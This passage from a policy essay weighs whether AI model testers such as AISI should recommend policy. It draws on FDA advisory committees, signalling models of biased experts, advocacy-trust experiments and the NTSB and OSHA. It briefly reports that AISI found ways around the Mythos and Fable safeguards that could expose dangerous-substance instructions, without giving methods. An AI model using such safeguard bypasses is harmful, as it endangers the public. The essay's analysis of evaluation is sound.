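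The committee and the agency also read the same data. Panelists work from one briefing by the company and another by FDA staff, who also write the panel's questions. A drug with two excellent trials will probably win support from both the panel and the agency, and the agency might have approved it just as quickly without a meeting. Daval and colleagues list three explanations for the high agreement, all consistent with their data: advisers often persuade the agency, advisers predict what the agency would have done anyway, or the agency sets up the meeting to favor the decision it wants.

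FDA leaders decide which questions go to a committee, and they have referred fewer over time. Daval and Kesselheim report that committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021, which was three drugs. This selection can distort the follow rate in either direction. If the FDA refers cases on which it is undecided, the committee has more influence over those cases than it would over an average drug. If the FDA refers cases in which it expects support, the follow rate will be high but is weak evidence of the committee's influence.

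An agency can also avoid a disagreement with its advisers by not consulting them again. The FDA approved 20 of the new drugs in the table after a committee voted against them, and it took none of them back to a committee first. Eight other drugs got a second vote, and the committee switched from no to yes on six of them. The FDA approved all eight. In 2021 its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third Pfizer dose for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorized one without reconvening them.

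*Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer 2011) examines FDA advisory committee votes on drug and device applications from 1997 to 2006, using the size of the vote instead of just the majority. Approval was more likely and came sooner when a larger share of members voted in favor. This is better evidence of influence than simple agreement between the majority and the FDA's decision, since an agency that treated the vote as a formality would have little reason to move faster after 12–1 than after 7–6. But a lopsided vote in favor is also a sign of strong evidence for the product, which would speed up approval by itself. The study also looked at the FDA's decision to consult a committee, but had data on that only for applications that ended in approval, so it could not show how the FDA handled the ones it turned down.

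In a regression by Zhang and colleagues, the FDA departed from its advisers more often when the committee was divided and when the question concerned safety. Media coverage, statements by members of the public and panelists' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. The result for divided committees is consistent with the advice influencing the FDA, since a split panel gives less guidance. It is equally consistent with the FDA and its advisers responding to the same evidence, because any two groups of experts are more likely to differ on close cases.

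*Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests* (Lavertu, Walters and Weimer, 2012) comes closer to measuring the effect of advice because it compares members of the same panel, who all had the same material. It covers the committee that advised Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, on which treatments to cover from 2005 through 2009. The scientific experts' votes correlated with the coverage decisions. Guest experts, who join for a particular meeting, seemed to matter most when the committee disagreed. Officials facing a split panel may have listened to the people who knew the treatment best, or guest experts and Medicare's own staff may tend to read studies in the same way.

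The same study separated technical questions from those closer to the coverage decision. Patient and consumer representatives were more optimistic about treatments than the regular experts, mostly on technical questions. When the question bore directly on Medicare benefits, the gap nearly disappeared. This fits Douglas's point about values in technical judgments, but not the expectation that experts will agree on the facts and lay members will differ on the policy.

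Canen and Iaryczower asked how often the committees are right, using transcripts of FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020. In their model, a member starts with some belief that the product is safe and effective, updates it as presenters answer questions, and votes to approve if

log(p / (1 − p)) ≥ v

where p is the member's probability that the product is good and v measures how much more the member cares about keeping a bad product out than letting a good one in. A member with v = 0 approves at anything above 50%, while a member with v = 2 wants about 88%. They estimated that seven of the 15 committees make the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time and four make it less than half the time. The weak committees had information about as good as the others had. Their low scores came almost entirely from v, so they were very good at approving good products and poor at stopping bad ones, or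 the reverse.

These estimates depend on the model, which infers whether a product was good from the pattern of answers at the meeting, not from what later happened to patients. If they are roughly right, an official who follows one of the weak committees is mostly adopting its attitude to risk, which is the judgment Rudner said scientists cannot avoid. Canen and Iaryczower also found that halving the time for discussion would generally make recommendations much less accurate. Panelists seem to learn things by questioning the presenters that they would not learn from the papers, so the FDA may well learn something new from the meeting.

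I think advice changes some decisions, mainly close ones, but no one can say how many because none of these researchers could observe what the agency would have done without the committee. To find out, officials could simply write down their leaning before the committee's vote and again afterwards, then count the changes.

### Advice as protection for the agency

Agencies also ask for advice to protect their reputation, as the political scientist Susan Moffitt argued in *Promoting Agency Reputation Through Public Advice*, a 2010 article on the FDA that Daval and Kesselheim review. According to RAPS, the society for regulatory affairs professionals, Moffitt found that drugs with priority review status were 3.75 times more likely to go to an advisory committee than other drugs. Priority drugs are often the first treatments for a condition, and there is more uncertainty about them. If one later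 harms people, the FDA can point to independent experts who examined the evidence in public.

The FDA said on its website in 2016 that advisory committees "lend credibility to the product review process", and its rules give priority for committee review to drugs that are the subject of major public controversy. Moffitt's work suggests that the committees also have benefits beyond credibility. *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that her later study of drugs approved from 1986 to 2009 found fewer safety problems after launch when a committee with few conflicts of interest had reviewed the drug. The sample of committees was small.

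Advisers gain some power from this arrangement, because an agency that uses their approval as protection draws criticism when it goes against them. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after its committee had voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the main study did not show it worked. The decision drew heavy criticism and allegations of political interference, as did the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021. But advisers have this power only in the cases that the agency refers to them. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 without convening a committee, and revoked the authorization after the evidence failed to support it. That December it took the first COVID-19 vaccines to its advisers, whose support helped people accept the vaccines.

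When Burnham used the AISI directors' letter in November 2026, it made his call for international guardrails more credible and may have shaped what he asked for. He had already been talking to the heads of AI companies the day before the letter's date, so it is hard to tell whether the letter changed his mind or supported a position he had already reached. The difference matters to the directors because in the second case they lent their reputation to a policy without affecting it.

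### The FDA's retreat from committees, 2025–2026

The number of meetings fell much further in 2025. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that September that the agency had held seven advisory committee meetings since Trump's return to office, compared with 22 over the same period a year earlier. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that committees would be more useful working out how to evaluate drugs for a disease, for example which outcomes a trial of a Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug should measure.

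Tidmarsh's argument has merit, because such advice would apply to many companies at once and would come before anyone knew which product would benefit. But the experts would no longer vote publicly on particular decisions, and those votes make it harder for the government to overrule them.

The FDA also disagreed with its advisory committees more often in 2025. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted three decisions against the committee's vote in seven cases, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024 (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). Two were approvals after a vote against, and one was a rejection after a vote in favor. Seven cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion, since three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate were 16%.

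FDA advisory committees did not meet for nine months after July 2025, and BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* described their return in spring 2026 as limited. During the gap, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, held expert panels whose members he picked himself, many of whom shared his views. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether these panels were lawful, since federal law requires agencies to announce advisory meetings in advance, hold them in public and publish the documents. An agency would follow nearly all the advice of a panel chosen for already agreeing with it, but that advice would have almost no influence on its decisions.

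In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly backed letting specialist pharmacies make four peptides that the agency had banned three years earlier over safety concerns (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). There was little evidence that the peptides worked, but wellness influencers had made them popular and the vote suited the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the agency lifts the ban, the decision will add to a simple count of cases in which the government followed its experts, even though the political pressure was there before the vote. On September 30 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit committee members, so it does not seem to be giving up on the committees altogether.

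### Mythos and Fable, June 2026

AI has nothing like the FDA's record of several hundred votes. The most useful cases come from June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable was essentially Mythos with added safeguards. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on June 16 in which one member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister confirmed that the models were by then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

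The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle over it among people close to the president, including his former AI czar David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Chris Fall, the US center's head, reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities, but his office's tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The center also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

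This account relies on press reports and anonymous sources, which may not include everything Fall's staff told officials in private. It is still plausible, because nobody had to consult the center, wait for its answer or explain a decision that went against its advice.

The case also shows how badly a follow rate can mislead. If the center's tests found serious weaknesses in the models, a researcher counting as Zhang and colleagues did would record the restriction as advice followed, even if nobody with any power had read the results. If the tests found nothing alarming, the same decision would count as a disagreement. Transformer does not report what the tests found. One peer in the Lords understood that Washington had acted because of security flaws in the model, but he did not say who had discovered them.

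The order of events is clearer in Britain, where the minister told the Lords that AISI had tested both models before release. Another peer said that AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model "regardless". He wanted a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not dispute his description of the findings, but she did not accept his conclusion and said that the government would continue to rely on regulators in each sector.

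So findings alone did not stop the launch, which was the company's decision. AISI had reported weaknesses, which are scores in the terms used earlier, but nothing on the public record shows that it recommended holding the models back, so the launch is not evidence that the experts were overruled. The tests may still have led Anthropic to fix some of the weaknesses and launch with the rest, which a count of launches would miss.

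In a written answer of April 28, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He gave no examples or number of changes, and he was the minister responsible for AISI, so the claim needs better support. AISI could settle the question by testing the released version of each model for the weaknesses it had reported and publishing how many were gone, without the details that would help an attacker.

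AISI's work on Mythos also reached people other than the developer. The minister said that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to respond to the models, and that the centre and AISI had published joint guidance on preparing defenses. If a bank patched its systems because of that guidance, expert advice changed its decision, whatever Anthropic did. Nobody seems to have counted these cases either.

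Transformer concludes that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, citing its work with other agencies and its technology chief's second job as the prime minister's adviser. Those are good reasons to think that officials listen to AISI's staff, but they do not show that the staff's advice changed any decision. The comparison is also uneven, because the American government was deciding whether to restrict a model, a power the British government did not have.

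## What recommending policy does to the evidence and to trust in it

The FDA's record suggests that expert advice changes some close decisions, so a government probably gains something by letting its testers recommend a course of action. But testers who want a particular decision may slant their reports, and readers who know what the testers want may stop believing even reports that aren't slanted. Economists have studied slanted reporting mostly with mathematical models. Social scientists have studied the loss of trust mostly with survey experiments, usually about university scientists, so their results don't apply directly to officials.

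### Advice that nobody can check

The standard model of slanted advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends a message about it. Sending the message carries no direct penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check whether it is true. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both.

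In the usual worked example, the unknown fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In AI evaluation, it could be how dangerous a new model is, and a minister would choose how tightly to restrict the model on the same scale. The minister wants the restriction y to match the danger m, and loses (y − m)². The expert wants the restriction to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, and loses (y − m − b)². The minister and the expert both know b.

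Suppose the danger is 0.5 and the expert's bias toward restriction, b, is 0.1. If the minister believed every figure, the expert would report 0.6 to get the restriction he wanted. A minister who expects this subtracts 0.1, so the expert reports 0.7, and the minister subtracts more. The minister then can't rely on exact figures, because the expert always gains by reporting a slightly higher one.

Vague messages can still work, because exaggerating to the next message up would move the minister too far. With b = 0.1, the expert can usefully send two messages, "lower" for a danger below 0.3 and "higher" for anything above it. The minister then sets the restriction at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "lower" and 0.65 after "higher". An expert who finds a danger of 0.2 wants a restriction of 0.3. He honestly sends "lower", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. At a danger of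 exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two restrictions, so either message suits him equally.

That condition fixes the cut at ½ − 2b, which is above zero only if b is less than 0.25. With more than two messages, the same reasoning makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. Intervals that grow this way fit between 0 and 1 only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where N is the number of messages. The largest N that satisfies this is the most messages that the minister can tell apart. The remaining variance in the table is the minister's average squared error after hearing the best possible advice.

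| Expert's bias b | Messages | Cuts between them | Remaining variance | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.0065 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

When b is 0.25 or more, the minister gains nothing by asking, because the variance is 0.083, the same as with no advice. In the middle row, a difference of only a tenth of the scale wastes more than a third of what the expert knows.

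The intervals also differ in width. With b = 0.02, the expert can separate a danger of 0.03 from one of 0.05 but sends the same message for everything from 0.64 to 1. An expert who leans toward restriction is therefore least informative about the most dangerous models, which are the ones a minister most needs to tell apart. An expert who leans toward industry can say little to distinguish one fairly safe model from another.

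These figures are the best case. Vaguer outcomes are also possible, including one in which the minister ignores everything the expert says. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the expert learns the facts, both sides can expect to do better under the most detailed set of messages. Under that set, the decision-maker gains as the two sides' preferences get closer.

The expert is also worse off when his reports are vague. With b = 0.1 his average loss is 0.041, which is the remaining variance plus b². If the minister could rely on exact figures, the expert's loss would be only 0.01. A tester with strong views about AI policy therefore has a selfish reason to welcome a rule that binds him to report what he found, as long as he accepts it before seeing the results.

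The model leaves out real testers' consciences, the colleagues who would notice a lie, and careers that last longer than one report, so it shows how much information experts would pass on if only self-interest kept them honest. The model does fit Canen and Iaryczower's finding that the FDA's weakest committees gave poor advice because of their attitude to risk, not a lack of information.

### A ban on recommending does not remove the bias

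In the model, a tester who thinks governments are too slow to restrict AI, or who hopes to work for a developer next year, is biased whether or not his mandate lets him make recommendations. If the mandate forbids them, he can still skew his estimates of harm, and the minister has less information for deciding how far to discount those estimates.

Ministers who don't know an expert's bias will guess it, often from politics. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, cites a 2009 Pew survey in which Democrats outnumbered Republicans 7 to 1 among federal scientists. It argues that the Biden administration saw career scientists as allies and that the Trump administration sees them as enemies. An administration that assumes a large bias will learn little from its scientists, however honest they are. A tester who says openly, "I would delay this release by a month," gives the minister a better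 basis than party registration for judging the tester's bias.

The right to recommend could still make matters worse by giving testers a stake they did not have before. Someone who publicly called for a delay in March has a reason to hope that the April retest finds weaknesses. The model leaves this effect out because it treats b as fixed, but public commitment commonly has this effect on people. This is a stronger argument against having the same person recommend first and test afterwards than against letting testers recommend at all.

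### Tests that others can rerun

Test results are harder to slant than opinions. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, the audience can verify whatever the expert presents, so the expert can withhold information but cannot lie. A government evaluation falls somewhere between the two approaches, depending on who else can run the test.

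Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and SWE-Bench Verified is public, so Z.ai or a rival could check the 75% score in CAISI's report. Outsiders can't check the 42% score on PortBench this way, because CAISI keeps the tasks private. Nobody can check an estimate of harm by rerunning a test, so it is close to the uncheckable advice in Crawford and Sobel's model. Evaluators therefore have more room to slant a report as it moves from scores toward recommendations.

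Before a commercial model goes on sale, usually only the developer and one or two governments can test it. The developer will carefully check any finding that makes the model look dangerous, since it could delay the release, but has no reason to correct one that makes the model look safer than it is. A mandate designed only to prevent alarmist testing will therefore leave lenient testing almost unchecked.

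Rerunning a test also doesn't reveal what the evaluator left out. He can withhold a result, and the rules on publication should address what readers should infer when he does. He can also choose which abilities to test and how many attempts to allow, and a second laboratory that copies those choices will get the same result.

An expert's bias can affect what he studies, leaving him nothing to withhold. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the expert chooses how much to learn, and less detailed study takes fewer resources. He has no reason to learn details he expects to withhold, so he studies the question more coarsely and reports everything he finds. For instance, an evaluator who intends to call every new model dangerous has no use for an expensive test that separates the fairly dangerous from the very dangerous. An auditor would find that his report matches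 his laboratory records perfectly. The bias would show up only in the tests that nobody ran, so a reviewer looking for it has to see the test plan as well as the results.

### The case for experts who care about policy

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, give a reason to doubt that hiring testers with no interest in policy would solve these problems. They modeled a civil service over time. Its staff can put effort into learning a policy area, but that knowledge is worth much less to other employers. Some of the staff, the zealots, care which policy the government ends up with, while the slackers do not. A legislature decides how much discretion over policy to give the staff.

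Gailmard and Patty divide officials into zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who don't. Zealots will study hard and stay in the job if that gives them influence over policy, but slackers gain nothing from influence and so have no reason to learn. The legislature can therefore have an expert agency only if it accepts staff with policy aims of their own. Gailmard and Patty conclude that "neutral competence", the old ideal of an expert civil service with no policy aims, is inconsistent with the incentives of the people who would have to provide it. Secure jobs help expertise develop, as does control over policy for those who care about it.

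The two models can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a tester with no stake in the outcome bothers to learn only whether the danger is above or below 0.5, and reports it honestly. The minister's remaining variance is then 0.021. A zealot who knows the exact danger leaves a variance of 0.031 if their bias is 0.1, which is worse, but only 0.0065 if their bias is 0.02. In this example, the zealot is the better adviser as long as the bias is below about 0.066. Nobody can measure a real tester's bias that precisely, but the calculation shows why hiring people who care and hiring people who don't can each be right.

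The zealot would be even more useful if the minister let him decide. He would always set the restriction 0.1 too high, which gives the minister a loss of 0.01, about a third of the loss from asking for his advice. That result depends on the bias being modest and on the minister caring only about accuracy. Britain has in any case ruled out this delegation by saying that AISI is not responsible for release decisions.

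Gailmard and Patty's argument applies only partly to AI evaluators. Knowing how to test a frontier model is valuable outside government, so people will learn to do it without any promise of influence over policy. Keeping them in government is harder. Someone who turns down a company salary to work at AISI presumably wants something the company can't offer, and a say in what the government does is an obvious possibility. Limiting testers to reporting scores might therefore lead the best of them to leave, even though it wouldn't make them less skilled. A right to advise may not be enough to keep them, since the staff in Gailmard and Patty's model have real control over policy.

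### Scientists who advocate

Shading may be a problem mainly in the parts of a report that nobody can check, but disbelief could affect all of it. People who have heard a tester call for a ban may also doubt his scores. Researchers have tested whether this happens by showing people a scientist's statement, with or without advocacy, and asking how credible the scientist is.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known of these experiments in 2017, using data from the summer of 2014. One of the team described it in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation. Participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. Depending on the version of the post, he discussed new evidence, discussed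 the risks and benefits of a range of policies, urged action on climate change without naming a specific action, argued for cutting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or argued for building more nuclear plants.

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes a study of 1,235 Americans, recruited online to be nationally representative. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, not when he urged action in general or made the specific proposal on coal. His advocacy did not noticeably reduce the credibility of scientists as a group.

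This is good evidence that a scientist can recommend a policy without ruining their reputation. It is weaker evidence that recommending does no harm, because the sample was split among several versions and the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. Participants saw one short post from an older white man who fitted their picture of a scientist. Conservatives rated him lower whether he advocated or not. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the study, quotes him warning that scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say anything they like.

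Several of the same researchers then tested whether controversy explained the nuclear result. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans an opinion article by the same Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the danger. Others also read a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing in restaurants, or a contentious one, such as a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. Participants rated Dr. Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8.

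The flu-shot law lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. No other proposal lowered it significantly, and the two severe-weather proposals and the mild climate proposal each raised it by between 0.26 and 0.29 points. Controversy can't be the whole explanation, because the contentious climate proposal made no difference to his credibility, even though people in a pre-test had rated it nearly as controversial as the flu-shot law. The flu-shot law may have lowered it more because it demanded something of every reader.

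The most recent experiment on advocacy, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 996 Dutch adults in January 2025. Everyone read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In half of the copies, he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the professor slightly more credible when he advocated, mostly because they found him more caring. However, readers who worried little about climate change tended to find him slightly less credible when he advocated. The researchers acknowledge that replacing garden tiles is an uncontroversial topic, and a testing institute is unlikely to be asked about policies that are so uncontroversial.

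Other results are less reassuring. A 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message about the need to change behavior or policy, according to *Preregistration*, the published plan for a large trial of ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists. van Sebille and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in the United States and Germany in which advocacy made a scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. That may be acceptable for a professor, but an evaluator most needs people on opposite sides of an argument to accept his measurements, so seeming less objective would matter more to him than seeming warmer.

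The effect of a recommendation on trust seems to depend largely on what the audience expects. Beall and colleagues report an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public, and others to believe that they mostly want to persuade it. Both informative and persuasive messages raised trust when they matched what people expected and lowered it when they didn't. A mandate is one of the few ways a government can set such expectations in advance. If AISI's charter said plainly that its directors may recommend action to ministers, people would expect them to do so. The 2023 paper leaves the question open, so a recommendation could look like a departure from their job.

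### What the public wants scientists to do

Surveys of general opinion are consistent with the milder experiments. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

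Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, close to the 19% who disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians at all. Most people who object to advocacy may therefore object to scientists having any part in politics. If so, limiting testers to reporting would win back only a few of them. But low disagreement does not mean overwhelming support, because about a quarter of the sample took the middle option on these questions. The survey also asked about scientists in general, so it shows what people approve of in principle but does not show how they react when a scientist recommends something they dislike.

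Americans are more divided over what role scientists should play in policy, according to a Pew survey of roughly 9,000 adults described in APS News' *Public opinion divided over role of scientists in policymaking* (2024). The survey also found stark differences between the parties in how much they trust scientists. Trust has fallen since Kotcher's team ran its experiment. CHIP50's *American Attitudes Toward Government Interventions in Science* reports that the share of Americans with high trust in scientists dropped from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, and among Republicans from 54% to 26%. Advocacy that did not reduce trust in 2014 might reduce it now, since readers who already suspect scientists of having an agenda need less persuading that they do.

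### Endorsing a candidate is a different act

The clearest damage in this literature comes from party politics. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how news of the endorsement affected readers. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new page design. He then asked about their trust in *Nature* and offered them articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants.

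| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | no clear effect |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | no clear effect |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | no clear effect |

Measured in standard deviations, the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of how well informed *Nature* was by about three times the loss that Beall and colleagues found for compulsory flu shots, though the two scales are not quite comparable. The endorsement also cut the share of Trump supporters who asked for the *Nature* article on vaccines by 14 percentage points, from 37% in the control group. It did not noticeably change anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

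Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. Zhang takes this as a sign that people learned something new about the journal and were not just reacting to a mention of politics. It also means that an institution known for neutrality has the most trust to lose. The experiment measured trust only once, right after people read the message, so the loss may have faded.

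Zhang reconciles his result with Kotcher's using Donner's scale, which runs from reporting facts to urging people to use political tactics. Backing a specific policy is some way along the scale, and telling people how to vote is near the far end. A testing institute that recommends delaying a model's release falls in the part of the scale that Kotcher and Beall studied, and no sensible mandate would let it endorse a candidate, as *Nature* did. The experiments leave the wide range between those two points untested, and Zhang asks what would have happened if the journal had criticized Trump just as strongly without endorsing his opponent.

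Government evaluators can end up in that gap without mentioning parties, because ministers speak alongside them. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results included the Commerce Secretary's remark about the danger of foreign AI. When Burnham read out the AISI directors' letter, it became part of his case for his own four guardrails. Neither institute endorsed anyone, but a reader who dislikes either politician may now associate that institute's tests with him. If Zhang's finding carries over, the loss of trust would be among people on one side of politics, and it could extend to the test results as well as the advice.

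### From professors to government testers

Nearly everyone in these experiments read one statement by one professor and then filled in a form. AISI's most important readers are ministers and companies, who deal with the same testers repeatedly and have money or careers that depend on the result. Four pieces of evidence help show whether the findings apply to these readers, though none settles the question.

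Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years*, analyzed five Finnish surveys from April 2020 to March 2022, with 5,448 respondents. Finland's state health institute had a key part in managing the pandemic. Trust in the main scientific institutions stayed high throughout, while trust in the health ministry fell early on. The public can apparently tell a government's experts from its ministers, even when both are working on the same crisis. But supporters of the right-wing Finns Party trusted both the institute and the ministry less than other people did. These are surveys, not experiments, so they can't show whether the institute's recommendations affected trust in it.

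*Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* looked at how political decision-makers judged policy pilots, including some meant to promote a policy. The researchers expected the promotional pilots to score below 3 for credibility. They scored 4.2, the same as the average pilot, and did best on the reliability of the people who ran them. Politicians may be used to experts who want something, and may judge them by their record. The result rests on only 35 responses about such pilots, so it is suggestive at most.

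Officials also bring their own hopes to the evidence. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested small cash incentives meant to get families to use college savings accounts, which most US states offer. The incentives made no significant difference, and policymakers had been too optimistic about them beforehand. A minister who has staked a growth plan on AI is in a similar position when a bad test result arrives, and will look for a reason to discount it. If the testers have spent months calling for regulation, that is an easy reason to use. A survey of people with no stake in the answer would not detect this tendency.

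Experiments on advocacy usually don't measure how it affects a scientist's credibility with other scientists. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from that of losing it with colleagues, who are the only people able to judge whether the work was objective. AI evaluators need colleagues at other institutes and at AI companies to accept their methods. If those colleagues conclude that a test was designed to support a recommendation, ministers will eventually hear it from them.

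The evidence suggests that a mild recommendation from a respected tester does little damage to trust in its findings, and that the damage grows when the recommendation is specific and unpopular or becomes attached to a political party. The AISI directors' letter described a danger without prescribing a remedy, so it is among the less damaging kinds. "Do not let this company release this model" would be more damaging, but it is also the kind of advice a minister is most likely to need.

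Trust in the testers' honesty is only part of what concerns companies. A developer may believe every number AISI reports and still hesitate to hand over an unreleased model to people who may advise the prime minister to block its release. Where access is voluntary, the developer can send the model late or give testers less access to it. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, so a policy recommendation from its staff would put fewer tests at risk than the same recommendation from AISI or its American counterpart.

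## Choosing between one body, separate units and separate bodies

If a government worries that making recommendations will harm its testers' reputation, it can have other people make them. It can put the two groups in different bodies or in different units of the same body, or it can let the same people do both jobs and accept the risk. The National Academies' Red Book advised against moving assessors out of the agencies that use their work. Congress had already separated assessors from those agencies for transport accidents and workplace hazards, with very different results.

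### Transport accidents: a separate body with a right to an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, whose agencies regulate airlines and railroads, so it investigated accidents for which its own department might share the blame. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the manufacturer's promise to make the changes instead of ordering them. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the department, on the ground that investigators must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies.

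The board investigates, states the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write or enforce rules. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and giving a timetable or reasons for refusing. The board then rates the reply and keeps the recommendation open in a public database until it is satisfied or stops pursuing the change. Companies and states also receive recommendations but are not legally required to reply.

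The board says recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure has the same weakness as the FDA's follow rate, and here the board itself judges what counts as adoption. It also doesn't show how much the speed of adoption varies. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the board began pressing for systems that automatically stop a train before it hits another. Congress required them in 2008, and the railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020. By contrast, after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations six weeks later, and the FAA closed that stretch of helicopter route within days. The board had the same legal powers in both cases, but closing a short helicopter route is cheap, while the train systems cost the railroads more than $10 billion.

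The board does not have to weigh those costs, so it can recommend whatever would have prevented the accident. The regulator must answer publicly if it decides a recommendation costs too much. Most agencies separate these two roles less clearly.

A similar body for AI would be better at investigating incidents than at testing models before release. For example, it could have investigated how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face in July 2026 and told both companies and the government what to change. But a full NTSB investigation usually takes a year or two, and even the 90 days allowed for a reply is longer than most of AISI's pre-launch tests. The NTSB also employs about 400 people, several times AISI's technical staff, and a new body would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI.

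A body that is independent of any department can still be subject to the president's control. Trump removed the board's vice chair in May 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to fire members of independent commissions, will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by such agencies. Designers of an American body today can't assume that a fixed term will protect its head from removal.

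### Workplace hazards: a separate body that OSHA need not answer

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 put research and regulation in separate departments. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, studies hazards and recommends exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, sets the legal limits.

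In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter for silica, a dust that scars the lungs of people who cut stone and concrete. OSHA adopted the same limit in 2016, 42 years later. NIOSH recommended a standard for work in extreme heat in 1972, and OSHA proposed one in 2024. Most of OSHA's chemical limits date from the early 1970s, and OSHA describes many of them as outdated.

The split between OSHA and NIOSH doesn't fully explain why OSHA standards take so long. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that a standard took more than seven years on average. It cited the many procedural steps and the demanding standard of evidence that courts apply. White House reviewers alone held the silica proposal for two and a half years. OSHA would have faced the same courts and reviewers if it had employed NIOSH's scientists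 itself. But the law does add to the problem by letting OSHA leave a recommendation unanswered indefinitely.

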